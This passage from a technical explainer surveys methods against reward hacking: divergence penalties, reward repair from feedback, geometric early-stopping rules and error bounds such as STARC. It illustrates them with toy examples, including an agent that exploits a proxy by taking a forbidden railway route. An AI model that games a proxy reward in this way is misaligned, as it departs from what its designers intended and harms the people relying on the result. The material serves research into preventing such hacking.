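χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new average of W is at most √χ². Solving the first equation for Z then gives

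average Z ≥ (average Z̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The new policy therefore has a higher true reward than the base policy whenever the gain in the proxy is larger than √((1 − r²)χ²). With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.3 standard deviations. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, such as taking the railway line, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

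Developers of language models usually apply a KL penalty to action probabilities instead. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for χ² and for visit counts, because a small change in actions can take an agent to very different states. In their experiments, penalties on visit counts gave better true reward in all the environments. In some environments, they found it hard to tune a penalty on action probabilities to prevent hacking while still allowing a meaningful improvement. This approach needs a base policy worth staying close to.

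In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the reference policy to correct the proxy. They train an agent on the proxy, collect judgments of whether the agent's run or the reference policy's is better, learn a correction to add to the proxy, and repeat. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy, so it does not hack the proxy in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also conclude that the repaired reward is unhackable in the strict sense on the set containing only these two policies.

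The second conclusion adds little to the first. Two policies allow only one comparison, and the repaired reward gets it wrong only if the trained policy is worse than the reference policy. The proof also assumes that the answers contain no errors and that the learned reward fits all of them.

The experiments didn't meet that assumption, because the simulated judges gave noisy answers, but the method still worked well. In traffic, pandemic, glucose and grid-world simulations, the trained agents outperformed the reference policy, and the method matched or beat every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried. When they trained new agents for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic simulations. It eventually deteriorated in the glucose simulation, so beating one reference policy at the end of one training run doesn't guarantee that a reward is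 safe to optimise further.

### Knowing when to stop

If a proxy points in roughly the right direction, a developer can also limit the damage by ending training early. Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true value often rises and then falls during training. The visit counts of all policies form a region with flat walls. At first the agent can move straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which also raises the true value if the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a wall, it has to move along the wall, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true value.

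In the two-state world, let the true reward be (4, −3) and the proxy (4, −1), which understates the cost of moving back to state 0. The agent starts by never moving:

| Point in training | Probability of leaving 0 | Probability of leaving 1 | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the wall | 1 | 0.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| End of the wall | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

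Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, and they bound how much value it gives up. Suppose we know the true reward is within θ degrees of the proxy. A step at an angle of φ degrees to the proxy is then at most φ + θ degrees from the true reward, so it can't lower the true value as long as φ + θ is at most 90. In the example, the two rewards are 36 degrees apart in the space of visit counts, so the agent may take steps within 54 degrees of the proxy. Sliding along the wall would exceed this limit, at 73 degrees, so training stops at the wall with a true value of 1.67.

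The rule is cautious because it has to work for every reward within θ of the proxy. The reward (4, 1) is only 22 degrees from the same proxy, so a designer who knows only the 36-degree limit can't rule it out. If it were the true reward, stopping at the wall would give a value of 3, while continuing would give 5. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training method that maximises the worst-case true value over all the rewards the designer considers possible.

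### Small average errors and large losses

Developers often judge a reward learned from data by its error on examples held back from training. Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that a low error guarantees accuracy only on behaviour like that in the data, but optimising the reward changes the behaviour.

Suppose one delivery trip in a thousand in the data uses the railway line. A learned reward is right about the other two routes but gives the railway line 11 instead of −100. Its average error is 0.11 on a scale that spans 110. It also correctly ranks nearly all pairs of trips in the data that differ in true reward, because only about 0.2 percent of all pairs include the railway line and another route. Yet an agent that optimises this reward takes the railway line on every trip and loses 110 each time, the largest loss possible.

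A low enough average error would prevent this. If the average error is e and the rarest route makes up a share m of the data, the error on any route is at most e/m. With m = 0.001 and e = 0.0005, no route is off by more than 0.5, so the route that looks best is at most 1 worse than the best route. Guaranteeing this would require an average error more than 200 times smaller than 0.11. The constant K in EPIC's limit plays the same role as 1/m, since it also grows when the data rarely include something that an optimised agent does often.

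### Two proxies under each test

The proxy (4, 0) for the true reward (4, 1) and the delivery proxy that assigns a reward of 9 to the railway line are both hackable, even though each has the same best policy as its true reward. The table compares what each approach counts as harmless and how it judges these two proxies. For correlated proxies, the base policy acts at random in the two-state world and splits its trips between the cycle path and the road in the delivery example.

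| Approach | What it counts as harmless | Proxy (4, 0) | Delivery proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | A proxy that reverses no pair of policies | Hackable | Hackable |
| Tolerance on the true reward | Reversals that cost at most ε | Costs up to 15% of the range | Costs up to 99.9% of the range |
| STARC | A small distance, from 0 to 2 | 0.17 | 1.68 |
| Correlated proxies | A fully optimised policy at least as good as the base policy | No hacking | No hacking |
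| Early stopping | Steps that can't lower the true value, given the angle between the rewards | Safe within 81 degrees of the proxy | None guaranteed, as the rewards are 114 degrees apart |

The approaches give different results for the delivery proxy because the test for correlated proxies evaluates only the policy reached at the end of optimisation. The robot described earlier, which used the railway line on 10 percent of its trips, came close to the best possible proxy reward, but its true reward was far below the base policy's 9.5. A developer who relies on this test therefore has to be confident that training will reach the optimum.
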